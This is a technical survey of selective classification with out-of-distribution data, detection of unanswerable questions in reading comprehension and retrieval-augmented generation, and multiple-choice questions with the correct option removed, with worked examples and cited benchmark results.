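Out-of-distribution detectors are designed to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. People who use a classifier usually want to avoid wrong answers, which is a slightly different goal. If anyone can send photographs to a classifier of cats, dogs and horses, some will show teapots and others will show dogs too blurred to tell from cats. The classifier should decline to answer in both cases. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, call this problem selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data. They count an input as out-of-distribution only if it belongs to none of the known classes, so the problem combines uncertainty about which candidate is right with uncertainty about whether any is.

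### The optimal rule

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best possible rule from three costs. The system pays c_in for declining a familiar input, c_out for answering an outside one, and 1 − c_in − c_out for answering a familiar one wrongly. Let p be the probability of the top class if the input is familiar. Let f_in(x) and f_out(x) be the densities of familiar and outside inputs at x, meaning how common inputs like x are in each group. The expected costs are then:

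answering: (1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) × f_in(x) + c_out × f_out(x)

declining: c_in × f_in(x)

Dividing both by f_in(x) shows that the system should decline when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) + c_out × f_out(x) / f_in(x) > c_in

The left side adds the risk of choosing the wrong class to the risk that no class is right. Setting c_out to 0 gives Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, misclassifying familiar inputs carries no penalty and the decision depends only on the density ratio f_out/f_in, as in pure OOD detection.

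Suppose half of all inputs come from outside the known classes, every wrong answer costs 1 and every refusal costs 0.4. Familiar inputs make up half the total, so misclassification has a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and c_in is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Answering an outside input costs 0.6 more than declining it, so c_out is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Now a dog and a fox both get a probability of 0.9 for "dog". Images like the dog are a tenth as common among outside inputs as among familiar ones, while images like the fox are twice as common:

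dog: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.08, which is below 0.2, so the system answers

fox: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.65, which is above 0.2, so it declines

Multiplying the two probabilities directly leads to the same decisions. With equal numbers of familiar and outside inputs, the density ratio gives the probability that softmax leaves out, that some class is right, as 1/(1 + f_out/f_in). This is about 0.91 for the dog and 0.33 for the fox. Multiplying by the softmax probability of 0.9 gives 0.82 and 0.30. With a refusal penalty of 0.4, Chow's rule declines anything below 0.6, so it accepts the dog and declines the fox.

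No fixed threshold on softmax can make up for the missing factor. Narasimhan and colleagues consider images for which all the known classes are equally likely. With four known classes, softmax gives each one 0.25 whether the chance of an unknown class is 4% or 96%, so any threshold accepts both kinds of image or rejects both. The largest logit can also fail because it, too, contains no information about outside inputs.

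In practice nobody knows the density ratio, so Narasimhan and colleagues replace it with a score from an existing detector. They measure the average loss on accepted inputs as the system rejects more inputs, and report the area under that curve, where lower is better. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers as the outside data, maximum softmax scored 0.318 and the combined rule scored 0.204. With textures as the outside data, the combined rule did worse than maximum softmax, scoring 0.461 against 0.350. The optimal form therefore helps little if the estimate of the density ratio is bad.

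### How better detection can cause more errors

A score can become better at separating familiar from outside inputs and worse at the combined task. Consider 100 images and two scores, each with a threshold that accepts 64 of the 80 familiar images:

| | Total | Score A accepts | Score B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, classified correctly | 60 | 57 | 50 |
| Familiar, misclassified | 20 | 7 | 14 |
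| Outside | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | | 15 of 72 (21%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

Score B is the better OOD detector, because it lets through fewer outside images while accepting just as many familiar ones. But its user sees more wrong answers. In OOD detection, accepting a familiar image counts as a success even if the classifier has mislabeled it.

Xia and Bouganis found this pattern in real detectors. They trained a ResNet-50 network on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it with nine sets of images from outside those classes. The network misclassified 19% of the test images from the 200 classes. The table shows the percentage of unwanted images that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of correctly classified images.

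| Score | Misclassified familiar images that pass | Outside images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 52.1 | 43.3 |
| Energy | 69.8 | 35.3 |
| ViM, which adds a feature-based score to energy | 78.1 | 38.1 |
| SIRC with maximum softmax | 52.1 | 35.0 |
| SIRC with entropy | 54.0 | 30.1 |

The energy score rejected more outside images than maximum softmax on average, but accepted many more misclassified ones. On one outside set of plants and animals, it was better at ordinary OOD detection but hardly better at telling outside images from correctly classified ones. Most of its advantage in OOD detection on that set came from scoring misclassified images more like correct ones. This makes sense because training fits softmax to the probabilities of the known classes, and a score that moves away from softmax loses some of that information.

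SIRC is Xia and Bouganis's own method. It keeps a softmax-based score S_1 and lets a feature-based score S_2 modify it:

C = −(S_max − S_1) × (1 + exp(−b(S_2 − a)))

S_max is the highest possible value of S_1. The developer sets a to three standard deviations below the average S_2 of familiar images, and b to 1 divided by that standard deviation. If an image has a top probability of 0.9 and an average S_2, then C is −0.1 × (1 + exp(−3)), or about −0.105. If its S_2 is instead six standard deviations below average, C falls to −0.1 × (1 + exp(3)), or about −2.11. This is lower than the −0.52 for a familiar image with a top probability of 0.5 and an average S_2.

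Because SIRC multiplies the two kinds of evidence, it can still miss outside images that get very high softmax probabilities. An image with a top probability of 0.999 and the same very low S_2 gets a C of −0.021, which is better than the score of the ordinary image with 0.9. The optimal rule adds the two risks, so no softmax probability can cancel a large density ratio.

The best score also depends on which images the classifier receives and how heavily each kind of error is penalized. Maximum softmax was best when misclassified images accounted for most of the total penalty, and other scores overtook it as outside images became more common or carried a larger penalty. ViM and energy did well when the outside images were very different from the familiar ones, such as textures and medical scans, but were always worse than maximum softmax when the outside images were similar to the familiar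 ones.

Xia and Bouganis point out that confusing the two reasons for rejection does no harm here, since the system should decline either way, but this holds only if every declined input is then handled the same way. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (Sasli, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the spectra of supernovae and other short-lived events in the sky, where an unknown class could be a discovery. Its system sends low-confidence spectra to a person but raises an alert when a separate anomaly score is high. Declining the least confident 10% of known-class spectra raised accuracy on the rest from 86.6% to 91.2%, and 72% of the declined spectra had anomaly scores too low for an alert.

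### Why familiar data are not enough

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reach a similar rule for a system that must accept some minimum share of familiar inputs. The best score is again the risk of misclassification plus a multiple of the density ratio. They also prove that no algorithm can learn the best rule from familiar data alone without assumptions about the distributions. Learning here means that, given enough familiar examples, the algorithm gets as close as desired to the best rule with high probability, whatever the distributions of familiar and outside inputs are.

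Suppose two towns use dog classifiers with identical training data. In one town, the outside inputs are wolves that look like huskies, and in the other they are foxes that look like Shiba Inus. The best rule declines many husky-like images in the first town and many Shiba-like images in the second. An algorithm that sees only the training data must produce the same rule for both towns, so its rule can't be the best in both.

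In this example, familiar and outside inputs overlap, which *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) identifies as one obstacle to learning. But Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that ruling out overlap is not enough, because infinitely many pairs of distributions remain consistent with any finite set of examples. They also find assumptions under which OOD detection becomes learnable, each of which excludes some plausible cases:

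| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| A minimum distance separates familiar from outside inputs | Unknown objects that closely resemble known ones |
| There is no overlap, and the density of one group changes only gradually | Groups that are dense right up to a sharp edge |
| There is no overlap, and familiar inputs are spread continuously over a region with no holes or dents | Unknown objects that lie between known classes |

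Even under these assumptions, there may be no fixed number of examples that is always enough. Such a number does exist if the familiar inputs occupy a region of limited size and there is either a minimum distance or gradual density. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data often have these properties. That is plausible for teapots and dogs, but much less so for classes closely related to known ones, such as many in Rozumnyi and colleagues' benchmark.

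### Learning from an unlabeled mixture

A developer can avoid these assumptions by recording the inputs that a deployed classifier receives. Nobody needs to label them. If a share m of this mixture comes from outside, its density is m × f_out + (1 − m) × f_in, so

f_out / f_in = (f_mix / f_in − (1 − m)) / m

The developer trains a second classifier to distinguish the mixture from the familiar training data and uses its output to estimate f_mix/f_in. If half the mixture comes from outside and fox-like images are 1.5 times as common in it as in the training data, their outside-to-familiar density ratio is (1.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 2. Dog-like images that are 0.55 times as common have a ratio of (0.55 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.1. These are the ratios in the earlier example.

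The remaining unknown is m, which Franc and colleagues can estimate if the outside distribution does not contain a portion of the familiar one. Some familiar images then have almost no counterparts outside, and for them f_mix/f_in is close to 1 − m. Their method, POSCOD, estimates m by adding a constant to the denominator of the second classifier's sigmoid. With this constant, the classifier's probability that an image came from the training data can't approach 1, which is correct because images of even the most typical dogs also appear in the mixture.

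Franc and colleagues measured the area under a curve of cost against the share of familiar images accepted, using ImageNet and five sets of outside images. The area was 4.2% to 7.4% for POSCOD and 9.4% to 17.5% for maximum softmax. The estimated density ratio alone did worse than maximum softmax on four of the five sets. Both parts of the rule therefore matter, even when the density ratio is estimated well.

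However, the outside images in POSCOD's training mixture came from the same datasets as those in the test. When Narasimhan and colleagues took outside images for training and testing from different sources, their method for learning from a mixture often did worse than their versions that used only familiar data. Training on a mixture thus avoids assumptions about every possible outside input, but it requires assuming that future ones will resemble those already recorded.

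### Conformal prediction

A system can also return a set of labels instead of one answer or none. Conformal prediction produces such a set and guarantees that it contains the right label with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen error level. This guarantee, called coverage, holds for any classifier, but it requires new inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration data, which roughly means that they come from the same source.

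The recipe in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) starts with labeled images that the classifier did not train on. Each image gets a score of 1 minus the softmax probability of its correct class. With 99 images and ε at 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. A new image's score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 scores, so it is at or below the threshold 90% of the time.

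Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 give a set with one label, while 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06 give a set with two. With three classes the set cannot be empty, because the highest probability is at least a third. With ten classes the set could be empty, but only if softmax spread the probability thinly over several of them, which would suggest ambiguity more than novelty.

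Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret a set with two labels as ambiguity and an empty set as novelty. This works best with a score that compares the image to each class separately, such as its distance from the class's typical features. For each label, the system calculates a p-value, the fraction of examples (including the new one) that are at least as unusual as the new image would be with that label. It keeps the labels whose p-values exceed ε. With ε at 0.1, for example:

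| Image | p-value for "cat" | p-value for "dog" | Set | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.60 | 0.02 | cat | One acceptable label |
| Blurred animal | 0.35 | 0.28 | cat, dog | Ambiguity |
| Teapot | 0.03 | 0.01 | empty | Novelty |

Unlike softmax probabilities, p-values don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) gets a similar effect by estimating how probable the image is given each class, instead of how probable each class is given the image.

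### Why an empty set is not a reliable detector

The coverage guarantee limits how often the system leaves out the right label of a familiar input, but not how often an outside input gets an empty set. For example, a system could ignore the image and return the full set of labels 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%. It would have exactly 90% coverage, but a teapot would be no more likely than a cat to get an empty set.

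Familiar images also produce empty sets. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues note that an empty set always counts as an error, while a set with both labels of a two-class problem never does. Among 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs with ε at 0.1, we would expect about 100 errors. If 60 sets are empty, 140 contain both labels and 800 contain one, the other 40 errors must be among the single-label sets, so 5% of those are wrong. If we then add 50 photographs of teapots and 30% of them get empty sets, teapots account for only 15 of the 75 empty sets.

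Sasli and colleagues tested conformal sets on spectra from 11 classes left out of training. With ε at 0.1, 77.5% of these spectra still got a single label, compared with 89% of spectra from known classes. One of the left-out spectra came from a blazar, a galaxy with a bright jet pointed toward Earth. The classifier gave 92.7% to "cataclysmic variable", a type of double star, and that was the only label in the set even with ε at 0.05. Coverage can also be uneven within the known classes, because the guarantee is an average. Sasli and colleagues set a target of 95% but found coverage of only 82.4% for the fifth of known-class spectra with the highest anomaly scores. Setting separate thresholds for different levels of the anomaly score raised this to 95.3%.

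Novelty may produce a larger set instead of an empty one. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) calibrated a classifier with 100 classes and showed it photographs of places. With one common score and ε at 0.1, the average set had 3.2 labels for familiar images and 6.2 for places. Weighting the score by energy raised the average for places to 86.8 and left the average for familiar images unchanged. But with a score designed to keep sets small, the same weighting raised the average for places only from 3.7 to 5.5. A set with many labels can therefore mean ambiguity or novelty, depending on how the developer built the score.

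*Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) takes a more direct approach with BCOPS, a method designed to return empty sets for outliers. BCOPS optimizes the sets for the distribution of the new data, and Guan and Tibshirani separately estimate the share of outliers it detects. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) also reports how often BCOPS abstains on outliers. Anyone who uses empty sets to detect unknown classes needs this rate, which coverage does not provide.

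Coverage falls when unknown classes appear, since a set of known labels cannot contain an unknown one. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show that coverage drops to between 60% and 70% when the target is 90% and 30% of cases have new labels. They restore it by adding a "joker", which stands for all unseen labels, to the set when a statistical test cannot rule out a new label. In its simplest form, the test's p-value is (M + 1)/(n + 1), where M is the number of labels that occur exactly once among n examples. For example, if 49 species occur exactly once among 999 animals, the p-value is 0.05.

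This approach suits problems like identifying species or faces, where new labels keep turning up and the rare labels in the data indicate how often to expect new ones. It works less well for the classifier of cats, dogs and horses. Every label in its training data occurs many times, so M is 0 and the test almost always rules out a new label. Xie and colleagues assume that the labeled data and the new inputs come from the same source. If so, some teapots should already have appeared among the labeled examples.

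## Questions whose answer is missing from the passage

Every phrase in a passage is a candidate answer for a reading-comprehension system, but sometimes none is right. A classifier of cats, dogs and horses has the same problem when someone shows it a teapot. People who build reading systems have an advantage, though, because they can write questions that a passage does not answer and use them to train and test a system.

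### Questions written to look answerable

In the original SQuAD benchmark (SQuAD 1.1), every question has an answer in a Wikipedia paragraph, and the system must pick the right span of words. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) argue in *Know What You Don't Know* that a system can succeed at this by choosing the span that seems most related to the question, without checking that the text supports that answer. They designed the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 to expose this shortcut.

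The crowdworkers who wrote the unanswerable questions saw each paragraph along with its existing questions. Each new question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asked for. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. It does not name the treaty, so the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" has no answer there, but the name of the act is a plausible wrong answer.

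Rajpurkar and colleagues scored systems by F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. On an unanswerable question, declining scores 100 and any answer scores 0. The best of three systems scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 but only 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, even though it had trained on unanswerable questions. People scored 91.2 on SQuAD 1.1 and 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0. A system that declined every question in SQuAD 2.0 would have scored 48.9.

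About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 exactly matched the plausible answers that the crowdworkers who wrote the questions had in mind. Unanswerable questions made automatically were much easier than these. The best system scored 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, but 83.0 when the unanswerable questions came from other paragraphs of the same article and 89.6 when a program made them by altering answerable questions.

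### The null span

*BERT* (2018), which introduced a widely used language network, describes what became the standard remedy. The network computes a vector T_i for each word i, and training adds a start vector S and an end vector E. The score of the span from word i to word j is

s_ij = S·T_i + E·T_j

For SQuAD 1.1, one softmax over all the words in the paragraph gives the probability that the answer starts at each word, and another does the same for the end. For SQuAD 2.0, the system has one more candidate, a null span that starts and ends at a special marker at the beginning of the input. If C is the marker's vector, then

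s_null = S·C + E·C

During training, the null span is the right answer to every unanswerable question. After training, the system answers only if the best real span's score exceeds the null span's score, s_null, by more than a margin τ. The developer chooses the τ that gives the highest F1 on a development set.

Suppose the system reads the paragraph about the treaty and gets these scores for two questions, with τ set to 1:

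| | "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" | "Which act dates from 1940?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Bald Eagle Protection Act" | 7 | 7 |
| Two other spans | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Null span | 9 | 1 |
| Top probability in a softmax over real spans | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Best real span minus null span | −2 | 6 |
| Decision | Decline | Answer |

A softmax over the real spans gives the same probabilities for both questions, so no threshold on those probabilities can separate the two. It also can't be trained on unanswerable questions, because its loss depends on the probability of the right span and these questions have none. The null span gives them a correct target.

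*Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (2017) uses a single softmax across several paragraphs so that their scores are comparable. This helps a system find the paragraph with the answer, but it doesn't indicate whether any paragraph has one, because the probabilities add up to 1 either way.

Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) used an earlier, simpler null option in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*. They added one learned number, the same for every sentence, to the lists of start and end scores. This number resembles the fixed logit of 0 in the image example, but the training data included more than 2 million unanswerable pairs of questions and sentences, so the network could learn to push the scores of real spans below the number when the sentence didn't answer the question. In BERT, the null score also varies with the question and the passage.

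If we treat the span scores as logits, a τ of 1 means the best span must be about 2.7 (e) times as probable as the null span. The margin can also correct for a change in how common unanswerable questions are. In SQuAD 2.0, about two-thirds of the training questions are answerable, but only about half of the test questions are. For a system whose probabilities fit the training mix, this change alone would justify a τ of log 2, or about 0.69.

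The rule compares the null span with only the best real span, so it does not quite measure whether any candidate is right. If three real spans each score 7 and the null span scores 7.5, the probability that one of the real spans is right is 3 × exp(7) / (3 × exp(7) + exp(7.5)), or about 0.65. The system would decline to answer even with τ at 0. Uncertainty about which span is right can therefore look like uncertainty about whether the passage has an answer.

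BERT reached an F1 of 83.1 on SQuAD 2.0. This was 5.1 points above the best earlier system and 6.4 below people.

### A direction for unanswerability

Modern language models write their answers instead of scoring a list of spans, so they have no null span to compare. A developer can tell a model to reply "unanswerable" when the text lacks the answer, but this does not work reliably. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, gave this instruction to 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions whose documents lacked the answer, and some refused to answer more than a quarter of the questions whose documents contained the answer.

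Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, look for the missing signal in a model's internal activations. They give the model answerable and unanswerable examples and record its activations h at every layer, at the positions just before the reply begins. For each layer and position, they compute

v = (average h for unanswerable examples) − (average h for answerable examples)

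To choose among the candidate directions v, Lavi and colleagues add each one to the model's activations on a separate set of examples. They then measure how probable "un", the first token of "unanswerable", becomes as the start of the reply, relative to all other tokens. They keep the direction with the largest average effect, which usually comes from a layer near the middle of the model.

The unanswerability score of a new example is the dot product of its activations with the chosen direction v, after v is scaled to length 1. Suppose activations consist of two numbers, and the averages are (5, 2) for unanswerable examples and (1, 2) for answerable ones. Then v is (4, 0), which becomes (1, 0) after scaling, and an example with activations (4, 9) scores 4. If the threshold is 3, the method classifies this example as unanswerable. The second number has no effect on the score because its average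 is the same in both groups.

Lavi and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on four datasets:

- SQuAD 2.0
- RepLiQA, which uses documents that are not on the web
- Natural Questions, which pairs real users' questions with Wikipedia paragraphs
- MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts

They compared the direction with a logistic regression classifier trained on the models' activations. The table shows recall, the percentage of unanswerable questions that each method detected.

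| Method | Llama, same dataset | Gemma, same dataset | Average fall on unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 83.6% | 81.9% | 7.4% |
| Trained classifier | 87.0% | 86.4% | 30.2% |

The difference likely arises because a classifier can give a large weight to any feature that separates its training examples, including quirks of one dataset. A difference of averages cannot single out a small but consistent quirk. On MuSiQue, however, the classifier generalized better until Lavi and colleagues reset the direction's threshold with labeled examples from each new dataset. Directions computed from other datasets then came within 2.6% of those computed from the dataset being tested. The ranking of questions therefore transferred better than the threshold, and a developer who moves to a new kind of text would still need some labeled examples to reset the threshold.

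When Lavi and colleagues added a large multiple of the direction to the activations, the models declined 96.8% of unanswerable questions but also 95.2% of answerable ones. When they subtracted the same multiple, the models declined only 19.4% of unanswerable questions and 2.0% of answerable ones. These results show that the direction affects whether a model declines. They are weaker evidence that it represents answerability, because Lavi and colleagues chose it for its effect on the word "unanswerable" and a direction for a general tendency to refuse would have the same effects. The classification results are better evidence because they use unaltered activations and the score must distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

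Some of the method's apparent errors were errors in the datasets. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified examples, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from Natural Questions:

| Cause | Examples |
|---|---|
| The direction gave the wrong result | 53 |
| The dataset's label was wrong | 26 |
| The answer was in the passage but not clearly connected to the question | 12 |
| Ungrammatical or ambiguous wording | 6 |
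| The passage made sense only with its title | 3 |

Of the 26 wrong labels, 18 were in Natural Questions. The 26% applies only to the method's errors, so wrong labels are much rarer in the datasets as a whole. When Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 random questions labeled "unanswerable" in SQuAD 2.0, 7 had an answer. A detector that agreed with every label would therefore still be wrong on some questions.

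### Answering and abstaining in one pass

In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether directions still transfer better when the alternatives are stronger. They asked Qwen2.5-7B whether each passage contained enough information to answer a question, using SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue. They compared the model's own reply with a direction, a small network trained to edit the model's activations, and LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. The table shows the average percentage of correct judgments.

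| Method | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Direction | 82.5 | 80.2 |
| Trained editing network | 84.2 | 67.8 |
| LoRA | 91.2 | 68.9 |

The direction lost 2.3 points on a different dataset, while the editing network lost 16.4 and LoRA lost 22.2. Both trained methods scored lower there than simply asking the model.

However, the comparison gives the direction an advantage. Luo and colleagues set its threshold at the median score on each new dataset, while the other methods chose whichever reply was more probable. The median corrects for a general lean toward "enough" or "not enough", and it suits these datasets because exactly half of their questions are unanswerable. If only 10 of 100 questions were unanswerable, a median threshold would still reject 50, at least 40 of them answerable. The direction's lead also varied widely between datasets.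 Most of it came from MuSiQue, while on SQuAD 2.0 asking the model was right 85.6% of the time, the same as a direction computed from SQuAD 2.0 itself.

Luo and colleagues mainly wanted to improve a model's answers and detect missing information at the same time, so they trained the editing network to improve answers instead of judging passages. This raised the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy at choosing the more plausible of two explanations from 50.8% to 72.5%. But the edits also changed the activations used with the direction to detect missing information, and the direction's AUROC on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 0.836 to 0.782. LoRA and two other ways of improving answers caused similar or larger losses in the same model. The interference was much weaker in the 7-billion-parameter version.

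One solution is to run the model twice, with the edits to get the answer and without them to get the score. To avoid the second run, Luo and colleagues trained another small network to reconstruct the original activations from the edited ones. This training needs no answerability labels, so the network can't learn the quirks of a particular dataset's labels. The reconstruction raised the AUROC on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.811, recovering 54% of the drop.

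They then tested the complete system on all 36 combinations of the four datasets, three model sizes and three editing methods. The one-pass system was more accurate than the original model in 31 of them and came within 3 points of the two-pass system in 34. On SQuAD 2.0, it raised the small model's accuracy from 59.1% to 70.0%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's only from 82.6% to 83.5%.

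Because the editing networks were trained only on answerable questions, the models largely stopped declining to answer on their own. Without the direction, their accuracy was between 15% and 55%. Improving how a model chooses among possible answers can therefore make it worse at recognizing when the text contains no answer.

### Whether retrieved documents are enough

Many language-model systems search for documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search normally returns the closest matches, even if none contains the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took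 a train from Paris to Marseille.

This definition does not require knowing the right answer, so a deployed system can apply it. Given instructions and one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

Joren and colleagues found that models declined to answer less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Yet the best models tested were right 35% to 62% of the time even when the context was insufficient. Sometimes they guessed correctly between two options, and sometimes they filled a gap in the documents from memory.

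A system that declined to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence in a logistic regression that predicts wrong answers. When the same share of questions was answered, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone. It made no difference for the model Gemma on MuSiQue, where sufficiency had a weight of zero in the regression.

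A passage can also contain enough information to answer a question and still be wrong, for example by giving a wrong date. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which a plausible but wrong phrase had replaced the answer. According to the summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), telling the models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. The latter study considers questions that the documents answer only in part, for which a single decision to answer or decline the whole question is too coarse.

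People can also disagree about how much inference to allow. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) asks a model five times what information is missing, takes the most typical reply and has a second model check whether that information is really absent. When the second model allowed reasonable inferences, the method was right on 69.5% of SQuAD 2.0 questions, compared with 82.9% for asking directly whether the passage was sufficient. When the second model required explicit statements, the method's accuracy rose to 84.1%. On another benchmark, FaithEval, the stricter check raised accuracy from 57.6% to 90.2%.

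One example suggests that strictness is sometimes justified. The question is who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria, and the passage lists the companies that run trains there. The lenient check inferred that these companies own the lines. But the government owns them, according to the sentence that the benchmark's creators had removed from the passage.

Chen, Hua and Xiao combine three signals that take less compute in a method called RINSE. The first measures whether the documents cover every part of the question. The second is a null margin like BERT's, taken from the passage where it is highest. The third is a direction in the activations of a small language model. The table shows how often each signal gives the sufficient member of a pair the higher score. Guessing would score 0.5.

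| Signal | SQuAD 2.0: unanswerable question about the same passage | HotpotQA: needed passage replaced | NeoQA: needed passage deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the question | 0.579 | 0.861 | 0.799 |
| Null margin | 0.635 | 0.644 | 0.508 |
| Direction | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.583 |
| All three combined | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.773 |

The null margin did no better than chance on NeoQA because the remaining articles still contained spans that looked like answers. Coverage did badly on SQuAD 2.0, where the unanswerable questions reuse the passage's words. The combination had the best average across six datasets, at 0.837. Asking the frontier model GPT-6 Luna directly gave 0.784, but its yes-or-no replies tied on 26% to 57% of pairs. Each tie counted as half, so a graded reply might have narrowed the gap.

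RINSE was only moderately useful as a filter in front of the 12 open models. It reduced the share of insufficient cases that the models answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but also reduced the share of sufficient cases answered from 86.1% to 78.3%.

### Answerability or surface mismatch

A detector could pass many of these tests without judging whether the passage contains the answer. If researchers create unanswerable cases by pairing questions with unrelated passages, each question will share few words with its passage. Chen, Hua and Xiao found that the share of a question's words that appear in the passage separated answerable from unrelated questions on SQuAD 2.0 with a score of 0.993. The score was only 0.573 for the unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote about the same passage, so results on those questions are hard to explain by word overlap.

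Other datasets are more vulnerable. On HotpotQA, a simple measure of word coverage scored 0.941, better than RINSE. When Chen, Hua and Xiao kept only the pairs in which both sides had the same coverage, RINSE's score fell from 0.853 to 0.776. That is still well above chance, so word coverage explains only part of its performance. A classifier that saw the passages but not the question scored about 0.76 on both HotpotQA and MuSiQue, so replacing a passage evidently leaves traces in the text.

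Luo and colleagues found a similar trace in their task about plausible explanations, where they made cases insufficient by substituting unrelated text. A direction already separated these cases with an AUROC of 0.905 at layer 11, which they consider too early for a judgment about sufficiency. They therefore base their main claims on the human-labeled datasets.

The same concern applies to Lavi and colleagues' directions. For Natural Questions and MuSiQue, they used versions in which a similar but unhelpful paragraph replaces the right one. A direction computed from these examples could partly measure how well the passage's topic matches the question. SQuAD 2.0 has a different weakness, because its crowdworkers may have favored certain wordings. A classifier given only the questions scored 0.607.

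The best evidence against a purely superficial explanation is transfer between datasets with different weaknesses. In the full version of MuSiQue, answerable and unanswerable cases use the same questions, so a direction computed from it cannot depend on how people word unanswerable questions. When Luo and colleagues applied this direction to SQuAD 2.0, where word overlap is nearly useless, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the direction computed from SQuAD 2.0 itself. A superficial cue could explain this only if it were common to both datasets and subtler than word overlap.

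Another possible confound is that a detector might register whether the model remembers the answer instead of whether the passage supplies it. Jain and Garimella found that GPT-4o could answer more than half of the questions in HotpotQA and a similar dataset without any passage. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests the same questions with sufficient and insufficient contexts, and links such knowledge to models' tendency to answer too often. NeoQA avoids the problem because its news events are fictional. On NeoQA, four methods that judge confidence in a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520, so they barely indicated whether the documents supported it. Coverage of the question scored 0.799.

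Results on questions without passages are weaker evidence. Lavi and colleagues report that their directions also detect unanswerable questions in SelfAware, a benchmark that includes philosophical and subjective questions. But Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that a classifier using only the words of the question separates SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87. On CREPE, a set of users' questions that sometimes contain false assumptions, word counts gave only 0.59, while directions of the same kind gave 0.74 to 0.78, which suggests a moderate signal beyond vocabulary.

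*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that directions that seem to represent concepts such as correctness instead reflect how concentrated the model's distribution of possible answers is. If this were also true of a direction that seems to represent unanswerability, that direction would measure uncertainty about which answer is right. Wagner's results on SelfAware are evidence against this. The model's answer confidence was about the same for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones it got wrong, but a probe of its activations separated the two groups almost perfectly. This evidence is not decisive, because the probe could have used the same differences in vocabulary as the word-count classifier.

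## Multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed

Deleting the correct option from a multiple-choice question leaves a question with no right answer among its original options. This is cheaper than paying crowdworkers to write unanswerable questions, as was done for SQuAD 2.0. If a language model chose the correct option when it was on the list, it presumably knew the answer and should be able to tell that the other original options are wrong. Researchers either leave only the wrong options or replace the deleted one with "none of the above".

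### How often models notice

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 language models on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. They first excluded questions for which replacing the correct option would not work. In a question about stages of development, for example, deleting "a fetus" makes "an embryo" look nearly right.

| Version of the question | Average accuracy |
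|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% |
| "None of the above" replaces a wrong option | 67.4% |
| "None of the above" replaces the right option | 35.0% |

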